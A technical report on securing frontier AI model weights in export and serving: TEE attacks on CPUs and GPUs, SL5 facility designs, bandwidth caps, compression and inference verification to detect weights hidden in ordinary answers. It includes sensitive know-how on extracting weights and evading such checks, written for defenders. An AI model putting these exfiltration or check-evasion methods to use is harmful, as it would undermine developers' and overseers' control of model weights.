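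Shen and Qin reported the firmware flaw in January and the fuse flaw in April. AMD acknowledged the firmware flaw, asked them to keep it secret until May 12, and published a bulletin. A firmware update can't replace a seed that an attacker already has, so a developer should take Milan off its approved list. The developer would lose little by doing so, because newer generations are available and Shen and Qin did not show that their attack works on those generations.

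Other software attacks on SEV-SNP appeared in 2026, including Fabricked and StackWarp. Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued updates with higher version numbers to address flaws like these. Such updates don't help if the attacker can forge the version number, as is possible on Milan.

### What leaked and what held on NVIDIA's GPUs

Gu and colleagues tested whether someone who controls the host computer can learn or change what passes between the CPU and the GPU. They used one H100 and a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, and recorded the driver's messages.

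The first test covered the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that set and report how it operates. A program tried to read the whole register space, about 4.2 million locations, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, so NVIDIA's firewall was hiding almost everything. But 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do.

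They then examined six kinds of traffic:

| Traffic | What held | What leaked or remained open to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Encryption of their contents | Status information was readable, and an attacker might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Transfers through the GPU's control processor | Encryption of the data | Timing distinguished large transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory errors | Encryption of their contents | A pointer showed when a new error occurred |
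| Management of shared memory | Encryption of the main work, and signatures on setup commands | Queue pointers and completion signals in the setup channel had no protection |
| Wiping of GPU memory | Signatures on the commands | Commands were readable, and an attacker could tamper with the signal that wiping was complete |
| Programs, user data and weights | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these results shows anyone stealing weights. Most of the leaks reveal when the GPU is busy and what kind of task it is running. Tampering with the order of commands is more worrying, although NVIDIA's signatures should stop an attacker from inserting altered commands into the setup channel.

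The last row matters most for an export. The weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA obtain encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts the weights, but they couldn't confirm how well. A developer that depends on this path should ask NVIDIA for access to the code or pay for an independent review.

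The GPU's memory holds the weights unencrypted. NVIDIA relies on access controls to protect them, and its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues agree that this would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. It is harder than putting an interposer in a memory slot, but an attacker with a billion dollars can afford to ruin many GPUs.

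Their single-GPU test also leaves out the links between GPUs. A 1 TB model needs at least 13 H100s with 80 GB each, and Gu and colleagues report that this generation does not encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs. Once each GPU has its share of the weights, these links mostly carry intermediate results, which can include information about users' requests. NVIDIA added NVLink encryption in the next generation, Blackwell.

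### Gaps that the SL5 draft identifies

Thiergart and colleagues find that Blackwell falls short of SL5 because its memory isolation and code checks depend on a CPU TEE. TEE.fail shows that an attacker who breaks the CPU's protected virtual machine doesn't need to break the GPU, because the data passes through that virtual machine before it reaches the GPU.

Their draft instead requires data to stay encrypted until it is inside the AI chip. If the data key also went straight to the chip, an interposer on the server's ordinary memory would capture only encrypted weights and an encrypted key. The draft requires the chip to resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data, including its computing cores, and suggests that the chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack. Commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so a developer would have to negotiate these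 features years before the chip went on sale.

A less obvious gap is that an attacker might combine permitted operations to extract the weights. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W:

y = Wx

Multiplying a layer's weight matrix by an input with a 1 in its first position and zeros everywhere else gives the first column of the matrix. Repeating this for each position would reveal all the weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs in 10,000 operations. Normally, the host receives only the output of many layers. But if it can choose the order of operations, it might run one layer and then use the ordinary command for returning results. Each operation would be signed and legitimate, so checking them one by one would not reveal the theft.

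In one of two remedies that Thiergart and colleagues suggest, the chip's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence, such as all the layers followed by the output, and returns no intermediate results. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the need to trust the CPU. A developer can't add such a check alone, because the chip's maker controls the firmware.

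The alternative is to fuse many operations into one larger program. If a single program runs all the layers and returns only the final result, the host cannot request intermediate results. The developer can build this program without the chip maker's help, but has to verify that neither it nor any permitted combination of programs reveals the weights. Large models run across many chips, so some intermediate results still have to leave each chip, and those need encryption.

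Serving is probably the easiest case for both remedies, because a model repeats nearly the same sequence for every token. Researchers who study a model's inner workings constantly need new sequences, often to look at the intermediate results that these checks would block. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both remedies as an open question. Neither would help against someone who can physically read the chip's memory.

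### Rack-scale protection and its cost

NVIDIA introduced its Vera Rubin generation in January 2026 as its first to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. The NVL72 version connects 72 GPUs and 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs, and protects both kinds of chip and the NVLink connections between them. The GPUs have about 20 TB of memory in total, compared with roughly 1.4 TB in a server with eight Blackwell B200s. A developer could therefore run a model much larger than 1 TB without sending its intermediate results through less protected links between servers.

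In a rack where NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU, the developer no longer has to trust Intel's or AMD's attestation keys, but a flaw in NVIDIA's design could affect both chips. Chuang and colleagues tested only Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show whether an interposer would work against NVIDIA's Vera CPU. Encrypting the links doesn't by itself make the chips resistant to tampering.

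Confidential computing used to have a reputation for being slow, partly because of how data reached the GPU. On the H100, software has to encrypt data and place it in unprotected memory, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to support a direct, hardware-encrypted path.

Blackwell's confidential mode encrypts both NVLink and the link between the CPU and the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The weights cross these links mainly when the model loads. After that, the CPU link mostly carries requests and answers, which are small, while NVLink carries intermediate results for every token.

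For a site with 1,000 GPUs, each 1 percent loss of speed is equivalent to losing ten GPUs. Losing a few percent would be worth it to protect a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but losing a third would tempt many companies to turn the protection off. Before deciding, a developer should measure loading and serving speeds with its own software and make sure any tuning doesn't change a setting the attestation is supposed to check.

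### Whether a guarded building is enough

The usual reply to the memory attacks is that an attacker can't install an interposer in a data center with guards and cameras. This is reasonable for a site that the developer or a trusted cloud provider controls. The intruder would have to reach the right server, open it and control its operating system. Staff normally switch a server off to change its memory, so an unexplained shutdown is a reason to inspect the machine and suspend its access to keys.

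Guards help only if the key service can identify the machines they are guarding. Sakurai proposes that an organization sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. The key service checks that the identifier in the attestation matches one of these certificates. An attestation signed with a key extracted from a server in the attacker's laboratory fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a processor the organization has not certified.

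In Sakurai's tests, this added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of an Intel processor, which is negligible when a machine is loading a terabyte of weights. The organization can also revoke a processor immediately instead of waiting for its maker to do so. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, but Sakurai's also covers AMD's and Arm's designs. The developer should register GPUs too, because Chuang and colleagues used an attestation from a GPU in another computer.

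Registration does not stop an insider from tampering with a server that is already registered. KU Leuven, one of the universities behind the Battering RAM attack, says that data center maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance could provide access to a server, and warns that the attack can leave no trace. Technicians routinely open servers to replace faulty memory. If they open 5 percent of a site's 200 servers each year, they have ten opportunities to tamper, or 100 across ten such sites. That is few enough for a second person to watch every repair, although this safeguard fails if the two work together.

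An attacker can also reach a server before it is delivered. The Hacker News (2025) reports that someone could install WireTap's interposer through the supply chain. X-rays might reveal an interposer left in place, but an attacker who intercepted the shipment could extract the key and then remove the interposer. The building's staff would then register a genuine, undamaged processor whose key the attacker already had.

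Sakurai leaves supply-chain attacks out of the threat model and makes the organization responsible for its purchasing. One suggested precaution, if the processor allows it, is to reset information on the machine that an attacker could later use to forge attestations. Buying directly from the maker and keeping shipments under seal would also help. These precautions don't stop a maker's employee from copying keys at the factory, and the building doesn't protect against a software attack like Shen and Qin's, which an intruder could carry out remotely.

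The argument is weakest at a site that the customer owns, because the guards work for the customer. The customer can take a server out of service for a week without telling anyone outside why. If the customer is the attacker, a certificate showing that the processor is in the customer's building provides no reassurance. Developers use TEEs at such sites because they don't want to trust the operator, but Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude the physical attacks that an operator is best placed to carry out.

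Until chips resist these attacks, a developer should assume that a determined customer with its own data center could eventually read the weights, so a contract and a valid attestation are not enough to protect the developer's most dangerous models. The developer can still export a model to such a customer if it would trust that customer with an unencrypted copy, or if it can keep the machines in locked enclosures and post its own staff on site.

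## Protecting the weights after they arrive

When an export reaches a serving site, staff copy the encrypted files into storage. If each of 200 serving machines then loads the whole 1 TB model, the site has 200 readable copies in the memory of its accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips), and possibly as many encrypted copies on local drives. A thief needs only one readable copy, so staff have to know where those copies are and how long they last.

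### Where the weights are readable

Encrypted copies of the weights can stay in ordinary storage. The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a large central store feeds faster drives inside the servers. Neither the store nor the drives need the data key.

To load the model, the serving program reads the encrypted parts into the CPU's TEE, checks each part's tag and decrypts the part. As Red Hat explains, the CPU encrypts the weights again before they cross the link to the GPU. The GPU then decrypts them into a region of its memory that hardware firewalls shield from the host's operating system and the cloud provider's administrators.

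The weights are therefore readable in the CPU's TEE and in the GPU. In the CPU, the program can hold a few 1 GiB parts at a time and overwrite them as it goes. In the GPU, the weights stay readable as long as the model runs.

| Place | State of the weights | How long they stay |
|---|---|---|
| Central store and local drives | Encrypted | Until the site deletes them |
| CPU memory inside the TEE | Readable | Minutes, while the model loads |
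| Link from CPU to GPU | Encrypted | Minutes |
| GPU memory | Readable | As long as the model runs |
| Crash dump or memory snapshot | Readable, if the protected system saves it unencrypted | Until somebody deletes it |
| Failed drive | Encrypted, unless it also holds a dump | Years |

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access readable weights to be inside the boundary that attestation covers. That includes monitoring and debugging tools, which developers can easily overlook. Some chips have no such boundary. elsiejang1 wrote that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. If so, weights on TPUs depend on the operator's ordinary access controls for protection.

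Attackers may also want to damage the weights. The authentication tags prove that a model was intact when it loaded, but they can't detect later changes in the GPU's memory. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers used Rowhammer to alter models on GPUs and make them much less accurate. Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring cells. A site can run a fixed set of test prompts regularly and reload the weights if the answers get worse.

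### Crash dumps and backups

When a program crashes, the operating system may save its memory to a file, called a crash dump, so engineers can find the cause. A dump from a serving program can contain weights. According to NVIDIA, the host can't inspect the memory of a protected workload, so a dump made by the host should contain only encrypted data. But the operating system inside the protected virtual machine can read that memory, and could write a readable dump to an outside disk or send one to a debugging service.

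The developer can turn dumps off in the software image that the hardware measures. An administrator who turned them back on would change the measurement, and the machine would no longer receive the data key. The same approach works for snapshots, which save a virtual machine's memory so it can resume later. If a crash happens only with the real weights, engineers can reproduce it in the training enclave, where readable weights already exist.

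A serving site doesn't need its own backups because the training enclave has the original, and a courier can replace a lost copy in one more trip. Automatic backups of the encrypted files would do no immediate harm, but staff might not find them all when the developer retires the model.

### Replacing failed parts

Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in such dense facilities fails daily and sometimes hourly. If each of the 200 machines has eight GPUs and 5 percent of the GPUs fail in a year (an illustrative rate), staff replace 80 a year, or about three every two weeks.

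A GPU's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a dead GPU normally contains no weights. But it still contains the secret from which it derives its attestation key. If the site returns the GPU to the supplier while the key service still accepts it, someone who extracted that secret could impersonate a machine at the site, so staff should take the GPU off the approved list before it leaves the building.

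Drives keep their data without power, and staff may be unable to overwrite one that has failed. Encrypted weights on a failed drive are useless without the key, but weights in a forgotten memory dump can be read without it. Destroying every failed drive is simpler than proving that none contains a dump, even if the site loses the warranty refund.

Replacement parts can carry malicious firmware into the site. Guo and Tomlinson warn that such firmware can remain even after staff install a new operating system or replace the drives. They are particularly concerned about the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in each server that lets administrators restart it and install firmware remotely. After a repair, staff should inspect and register the machine as if it were new.

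### Erasing a retired model

To retire a model, the developer has to make every copy unreadable, including backups that nobody remembers. Destroying the keys can do this at once, but only if the developer planned for it, because each package includes a wrapped copy of the data key. Anyone who saved a package could still recover the data key with the site's wrapping key.

A site should create a new wrapping key for every release, so that destroying a key affects only one model at that site. If all its models shared one key, the site couldn't destroy it without losing access to the models it still serves.

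Destroying the keys leaves any readable weights in memory. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if software fails to clear a GPU's memory after a task, the next customer to use that GPU may be able to read what is left. The serving program should overwrite the weights before it exits. Staff should then switch the machine off, because Gu and colleagues found that an attacker might be able to tamper with the signal that wiping is complete.

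One commercial product already relies on power loss to protect the weights. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers Gemini on servers that Google does not own. According to *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, the model vanishes when the server is unplugged. That can be true only if the drives contain neither readable weights nor a key that would decrypt them.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a "secure weight module", much like the tamper-resistant device RAND described in 2024. The module would avoid many of these problems because it would have no general-purpose software that could write a crash dump and would expose only a minimal interface enforced by hardware. Staff would still need a safe way to load the weights and to destroy failed modules.

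### What existing standards leave out

Few written rules cover how to handle weights at a serving site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines whether widely used standards, including NIST's catalog, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, suit data centers that train frontier models. These standards' most basic omission is that they don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data, so a company could presumably pass an audit without listing where its copies of the weights are.

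Another gap is in monitoring the networks that connect accelerators. Conventional security tools inspect traffic entering or leaving a data center, but most traffic in an AI cluster runs between chips. The foundation finds that these networks have no points where such tools could inspect the traffic, and that monitoring may be infeasible at the speeds the networks run. Outside classified facilities, the standards also rarely require enough protection against stray electronic signals.

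The foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to NIST's catalog, though it does not consider the existing standards wrong. It analyzed only training sites with a single owner, and expects inference to complicate the problem further.

Guo and Tomlinson cover both training and inference, and conclude that AI data centers have no established security standards. Their draft includes several protections relevant to exporting weights, such as human approval before a model goes into production and, for some high-security sites, limits on how fast data can leave. They leave the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate project. They don't address crash dumps or the disposal of failed parts. Until a standard does, developers should set rules for both in their contracts with serving sites.

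### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design for SL5 inference facilities, which it calls secure inference data centers, is much stricter than these standards. The facilities would protect the algorithms and users' data as well as the weights.

Strict partitions separate the facility's systems, and data diodes make some connections one-way. One partition might receive users' requests while another runs the model. A request could enter the model's partition through one diode, and the answer could leave through another. An intruder who took over the partition that receives requests would have no ordinary two-way connection to the machines that hold the weights.

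The partitions communicate through what RAND calls "cross-realm protocols", which RAND wants formally verified. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design has a certain property in every possible case, whereas testing checks only some cases. Designers might prove, for example, that no sequence of requests can make the model's partition send anything except correctly formatted answers. The proof would not rule out an answer whose wording secretly encoded part of the weights, nor would it cover a chip flaw that the mathematical description left out.

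Large programs are very hard to verify, so RAND recommends including only the features that the facility needs. It calls its method "concept-to-circuit" and reserves formal methods for the components that require the most assurance. It helps that the software doesn't change, because changing a verified component means proving it correct again.

Weights could enter such a site through an inbound diode:

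1. Couriers bring the encrypted drives to a receiving room, where staff connect them to a computer on the outer side of the diode.
2. The files pass through the diode to the model's partition.
3. The model's partition checks the custodians' signatures and the authentication tags.
4. A key service inside the site unwraps the data key, which arrived with the files.

The site cannot make the usual exchange with a remote key service because no reply can get out through the inbound diode. It would instead create its wrapping keys in advance and give the developer the public halves when the site registers. The diode can be fast without helping a thief, since nothing can leave through it. The weights could leave electronically only through the channel that carries answers out, and designers can limit that channel's speed separately.

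RAND acknowledges that these facilities are unsuitable for many purposes because of their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. Limited connectivity is probably the biggest obstacle for a commercial service, because many customers want models that can search the web and operate other software. Fixed software would also make it hard to keep up with a new model every 40 days or so. New weights with the same architecture might run on the existing software, but a new architecture would probably need newly verified software.

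In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. It now believes developers can build these facilities with proven technologies. But it also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so its confidence is based on the individual technologies, not on experience with a finished site.

### Models in a cloud provider's accounts

Most commercial serving sites are far more open. Amazon Bedrock runs models from several companies in AWS's own cloud. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS has a separate deployment account for each model provider, and the providers can't access these accounts. This keeps users' prompts away from the providers.

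The developer gives AWS a working copy of the weights and can't log in to see how AWS handles it. AWS presumably controls the encryption keys too, since it has to load the model without the developer's help. The developer therefore relies on AWS's security and staff, and on the contract. That may be reasonable, because AWS has far more experience running secure data centers than most AI companies.

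A developer may have to trust several such providers. As elsiejang1 notes, in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company with partnerships across AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

### Models on customers' premises

Some customers want the model in their own building. According to Fortanix, companies refuse to send regulated data to an outside cloud, while AI developers refuse to hand over their weights. NVIDIA's reference design is meant to resolve this deadlock by giving the developer exclusive control of the weights on the customer's premises. But the customer still has the drives that hold the encrypted weights and the chips that decrypt them, so the developer's control depends on the keys and the TEE.

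Google sells a version of this as Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud. In the internet-connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in a Google-certified configuration, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The model runs in confidential virtual machines. Google manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The people replacing failed parts therefore work for the customer or its contractors, and the TEE.fail research covered the server's generation of Intel processors.

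The server must stay in contact with Google so that Google can keep checking its attestation. If the server loses contact for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until contact resumes. This lets Google stop the model in a dispute with the customer. The shutdown does little against theft, because a customer who had broken into the virtual machine could copy the weights while the server was still in contact.

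Google also offers a version for sites with no outside connection, where such a check is impossible. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese company KDDI among the early adopters.

The connected version's documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model from Google's faster, lighter line. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* describes a newer offering with Gemini 3 Flash. Losing either model would hurt Google less than losing its best one. SpaceXAI has announced a bolder plan to offer its latest models, including Grok, on customers' premises through Dell. NVIDIA said in May 2026 that its confidential computing would protect the weights, but neither NVIDIA nor Dell said in these announcements who would hold the keys.

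| Arrangement | Who has the machines and the encrypted weights | Who controls the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Presumably AWS |
| Gemini on customers' premises, connected version | The customer | Presumably Google, which manages the software and attestation |
| Grok through Dell | The customer | Not announced |
| NVIDIA's reference design | The customer | The model's developer |

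A common format for stating which machines may unlock a model could make these arrangements easier to check. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware. But the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so it didn't test whether the standard works with real hardware.

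### How the risk grows with the number of sites

Every additional site gives an attacker another chance at the same weights. Suppose that each of n sites has a probability p of a breach in a given year, and that the breaches are independent. All the sites stay safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1 percent and 20 sites, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The values of p here and in the table are illustrative, not measured.

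| Number of sites | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 23% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |

To bring the total risk across 20 sites down to 1 percent, the developer would have to reduce the risk at each site to about 0.05 percent. A proprietary model could plausibly have 100 sites, since NVIDIA says that 5,000 enterprises run AI workloads on Dell's systems, and only 2 percent of them would need to host it.

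Sites also differ in risk, and the worst one can add more than all the others combined. If 19 sites have a risk of 0.1 percent each and one has a risk of 5 percent, the total risk is 6.8 percent. Without the weak site, it is 1.9 percent. elsiejang1 similarly argues that the weakest chip or data center running a model determines how safe its weights are.

Breaches are correlated across sites because many sites use the same chips, firmware and serving program. If every breach came from one shared flaw that opened all the sites at once, 20 sites with p = 1 percent would have a total risk of 1 percent, rather than the 18 percent for independent breaches. More realistically, a shared flaw adds to each site's own risk. If there is also a 5 percent chance of such a flaw, the total is about 6 percent for one site and 22 percent for 20. The developer could reduce the shared risk by fixing the common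 software, but not by guarding one building better.

Using different hardware at each site gives an attacker more chances to find a usable flaw. If three types of chip each have an independent 5 percent chance of having one, the chance that at least one type does is 14 percent. The attacker needs only one, whereas getting past two encryptors in series requires a flaw in both. Variety does improve reliability, since a single flaw is less likely to force every site to shut down.

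Some inference providers have security failures. The security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts that contained made-up secrets, then checked whether anybody tried to use them. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them after the test revealed a breach or misuse. One of the three apparently runs all its models in TEEs. The test is weak evidence about the risk to weights at a large cloud provider, because it involved users' prompts rather than weights and three providers are a small sample.

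The most direct way to reduce the risk is to use fewer sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights in a small number of places, such as the data center that trained the model, because inspectors monitoring how a model is used have to monitor every copy. This would also make theft less likely. With three sites and p = 1 percent, the yearly risk of theft is about 3 percent instead of 18.

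## Serving the model where it was trained

A developer can limit serving to one site by running the model in the training enclave. Users' requests then enter the enclave, and only the answers leave. The developer doesn't have to package the model, send couriers or release a data key to a distant machine. A stolen data key is also of little use if no encrypted copy exists outside the enclave. Whether the enclave stays isolated depends on how much text has to leave it.

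### Three layouts

The simplest layout puts training and serving in one enclave. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft permits this because its weight enclaves are meant for all work that needs direct access to the weights. Staff elsewhere on the SL5 network send a request through a controlled interface, a machine in the enclave runs the model, and the answer is sent back under the outbound cap. When training ends, the weights only have to move to other machines in the same facility.

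The drawback is that the serving machines process text from outside. An intruder who took one over with a malicious request would be on the same network as the machines training the next model. The developer can divide the enclave and let finished weights pass from the training part to the serving part through a data diode. An intruder in the serving part could still steal the current model, but couldn't use that connection to reach the next one. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings.

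A second layout puts training and serving in separate halls on one campus, joined by the hardened, alarmed conduit that the SL5 draft requires even for encrypted traffic. A fast line in the conduit would carry finished models to the serving hall. The training hall could keep its own low cap on outbound bandwidth, and the staff who run the public service would never need to enter it. The draft bans links between facilities, and it is unclear whether two halls on one campus count as one facility. If they don't, staff would have to carry drives between them. Either way, a usable copy of the model ends up in a hall with an outbound connection fast enough to serve customers, and that hall needs as much protection as a distant serving site.

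In the third layout, the training cluster becomes the serving site when its run ends, and the developer trains the next model elsewhere. Staff delete the training data, the optimizer state and old checkpoints, then reinstall the software before opening a channel for users. Reinstalling matters because an intruder may have planted a program during training that could use this faster channel to send data out.

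Serving a model on the cluster that trained it works best for a developer that trains a few models from scratch. A developer that released a new model every 40 days and kept each one available for a year would need about nine such clusters. If it built each new model on the previous one, it would have to move the old weights to the new cluster anyway.

### How many users fit under an outbound cap

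A single stream of text is tiny. At 50 tokens a second and about 4 bytes per token, it takes 200 bytes a second, or 1.6 kbit/s. A million simultaneous streams take:

1,000,000 × 200 bytes × 8 bits = 1.6 Gbit/s

An intruder who controlled that whole channel could send out 1 TB in about 83 minutes. The table shows how many streams fit under slower caps.

| Outbound cap | Continuous text streams | Time to copy 1 TB |
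|---|---|---|
| 13 kbit/s (RAND's SL4 example) | 8 | 20 years |
| 154 kbit/s (RAND's SL5 limit) | 96 | 20 months |
| 1 Mbit/s | 625 | 93 days |
| 1.6 Gbit/s | 1,000,000 | 83 minutes |

If the cap is just large enough for legitimate traffic, copying the model takes a thief as long as sending the same number of bytes to users. To protect a 1 TB model for a year, the developer could send users at most 1 TB in that year, or 250 billion tokens. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 133 billion tokens, so OpenAI's users would have used up the year's allowance in two days.

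Thiergart and colleagues make the cap conditional on protected models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Outputs for a company's own staff are small enough to meet this condition easily. If each employee received 25,000 tokens (100 KB) a day, RAND's 50 GB a month would be enough for more than 16,000 employees, provided nothing else had to leave.

AI agents doing research are harder to serve this way. A thousand of them writing continuously would send out 518 GB a month, ten times RAND's limit. The developer could move the machines that receive this text into the enclave, but only tested and signed code may run there, and research agents constantly write new code. Under the SL5 draft, their experiments therefore run in the wider network.

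The times in the table are also optimistic for the defender. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could compress stolen weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. With 16-fold compression, the 83 minutes would fall to about five.

### Sending less text out

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the output. The enclave can remove the model's "thinking tokens", the reasoning it writes before an answer. It can also combine results or extract only the necessary information. For research, the strongest model can send a high-level plan to less capable models in the wider network, which carry it out. If nine of every ten tokens were reasoning that users didn't need, removing them would cut the output of a million streams from 1.6 Gbit/s to 160 Mbit/s. Copying 1 TB at that rate would take 14 hours.

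Compression can reduce the visible text further. If copies of a small language model run inside and outside the enclave, both make the same predictions about the next token, so the enclave only has to send enough information to correct them. Predictable tokens need almost no data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) adapted the small model to different topics and compressed chatbot text this way to about 1.7 bits per token, a tenth of the baseline of about 17 bits. Having the strong model shorten its answers before compression reduced this to about 0.65 bits per original token on competition mathematics.

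The next table applies these results to a million streams of visible text, assuming the developer lowers the cap to match the compressed traffic.

| What leaves the enclave | Bits per original token | Rate for a million streams | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 1.6 Gbit/s | 83 minutes |
| Compressed text | 1.7 | 85 Mbit/s | 26 hours |
| Short rewrites, compressed | 0.65 | 33 Mbit/s | 3 days |
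| Greenblatt's optimistic case | 0.1 | 5 Mbit/s | 19 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers per 500-token reply | 0.02 | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

The last row comes from an unusual method that Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models:

1. Haiku, the small model, drafts an answer outside the enclave and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it.
2. Opus, the large model, answers the questions inside the enclave.
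3. Haiku revises its draft and sends it to the user.

Only ten bits have to leave for each reply. Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions.

This would make mass public serving possible under a 1 Mbit/s cap, but the quality would be far below the large model's. On a set of Python problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved, the method fixed 38 percent, compared with 36 percent when Haiku answered its own questions, so nearly all the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, the figures were 8 and 6.5 percent. Opus also had access to the correct answer when it replied, which it wouldn't have with a real user. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues did not test the method on open-ended work such as writing or giving advice.

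Greenblatt gives the strongest argument for serving the public under an upload limit. A developer that expected to generate far more text than its model had parameters would usually do better to spend more on training, so the total output of its best model may be similar in size to the model. In one illustration, a future 100 TB model writes a short book for every person on Earth. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books total 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size.

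For a 1 TB model, however, the same books would be ten times the size of the weights. Greenblatt originally gave the idea about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building. In a later note, Greenblatt found it somewhat less compelling because developers had moved toward smaller models, although hidden reasoning partly offsets this. In early tests, compression got below 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 bits without further measures.

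### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

Taking over the whole channel would cut off the customers, so a thief who wanted to stay unnoticed would have to hide the weights in answers that looked normal. A separate machine can check for this by testing whether the model would have produced a given answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such checks would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200. The same factor would lengthen an 83-minute theft to about 12 days.

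These checks cannot close the channel, because a serving site has to send answers. According to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), they also do not stop the theft of small secrets. Unlike a hardware cap, they stop working if an intruder takes over the checking machine.

An attacker inside the enclave may not need to copy the weights. Greenblatt points out that the attacker could run the model there without monitoring and send out only its answers. This is less damaging than stealing the weights because the developer can stop it, but no limit on outbound data prevents it.

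A company can therefore serve a model where it was trained and keep the cluster isolated if it serves only its own staff and a limited group of outside users. A mass public service needs so much bandwidth that the cap alone no longer protects a 1 TB model.

### Finding enough power and chips

A developer that trains and serves a model at one site needs enough power and chips there for both. Large AI data centers often need gigawatts of electricity, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). In parts of the United States, securing power and a grid connection can take years, and some counties have halted new data center construction.

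How much bigger the site must be depends on the share of computing that goes to serving (inference), and the evidence on that share conflicts. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's 2026 conclusion that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would not overtake training until 2027. An August 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI found the trend unclear. A developer that needed 1 GW for training would need 2 GW at the site if serving took half of the total, and 3 GW if it took two-thirds.

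When training and serving share a site, training can use idle serving machines at night. But the developer can't easily rent more capacity elsewhere when a model becomes popular. A company like Anthropic would also give up much of the flexibility it gets from using three clouds and several kinds of chip.

### Delay and data-location laws

Serving a model from a distant training site adds little to the time a user waits for a full answer. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip to a site 10,000 km away takes at least 100 milliseconds. Real routes are longer, so 150 milliseconds is a reasonable guess. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second, and the network delay adds only 1.5 percent to that because the user waits for it once, before the first words appear.

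Most people asking for text would barely notice the added delay of using a model in a distant data center. The delay is more noticeable in a spoken conversation, or when an agent has to wait for a distant program after every step. A hundred such steps would add 15 seconds. Brookings notes that serving near users improves performance and can lower bandwidth costs.

Data-location laws can be a firmer obstacle. If a country requires certain records to stay within its borders, a hospital or bank there can't send them to a foreign training enclave, however well the developer protects them. The developer would have to give up those customers, offer them a different model, or persuade them to remove the restricted data from their requests.

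### When the only site fails

A single site that is down 0.1 percent of the time leaves customers without service for almost nine hours a year. If two independent sites could each carry the full load, both would be down at once for about half a minute a year. With a single site, one fire or power failure could also stop both the current service and the next model's training.

Physical attack is a real risk. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. The strikes also show that sites in the same region don't fail independently.

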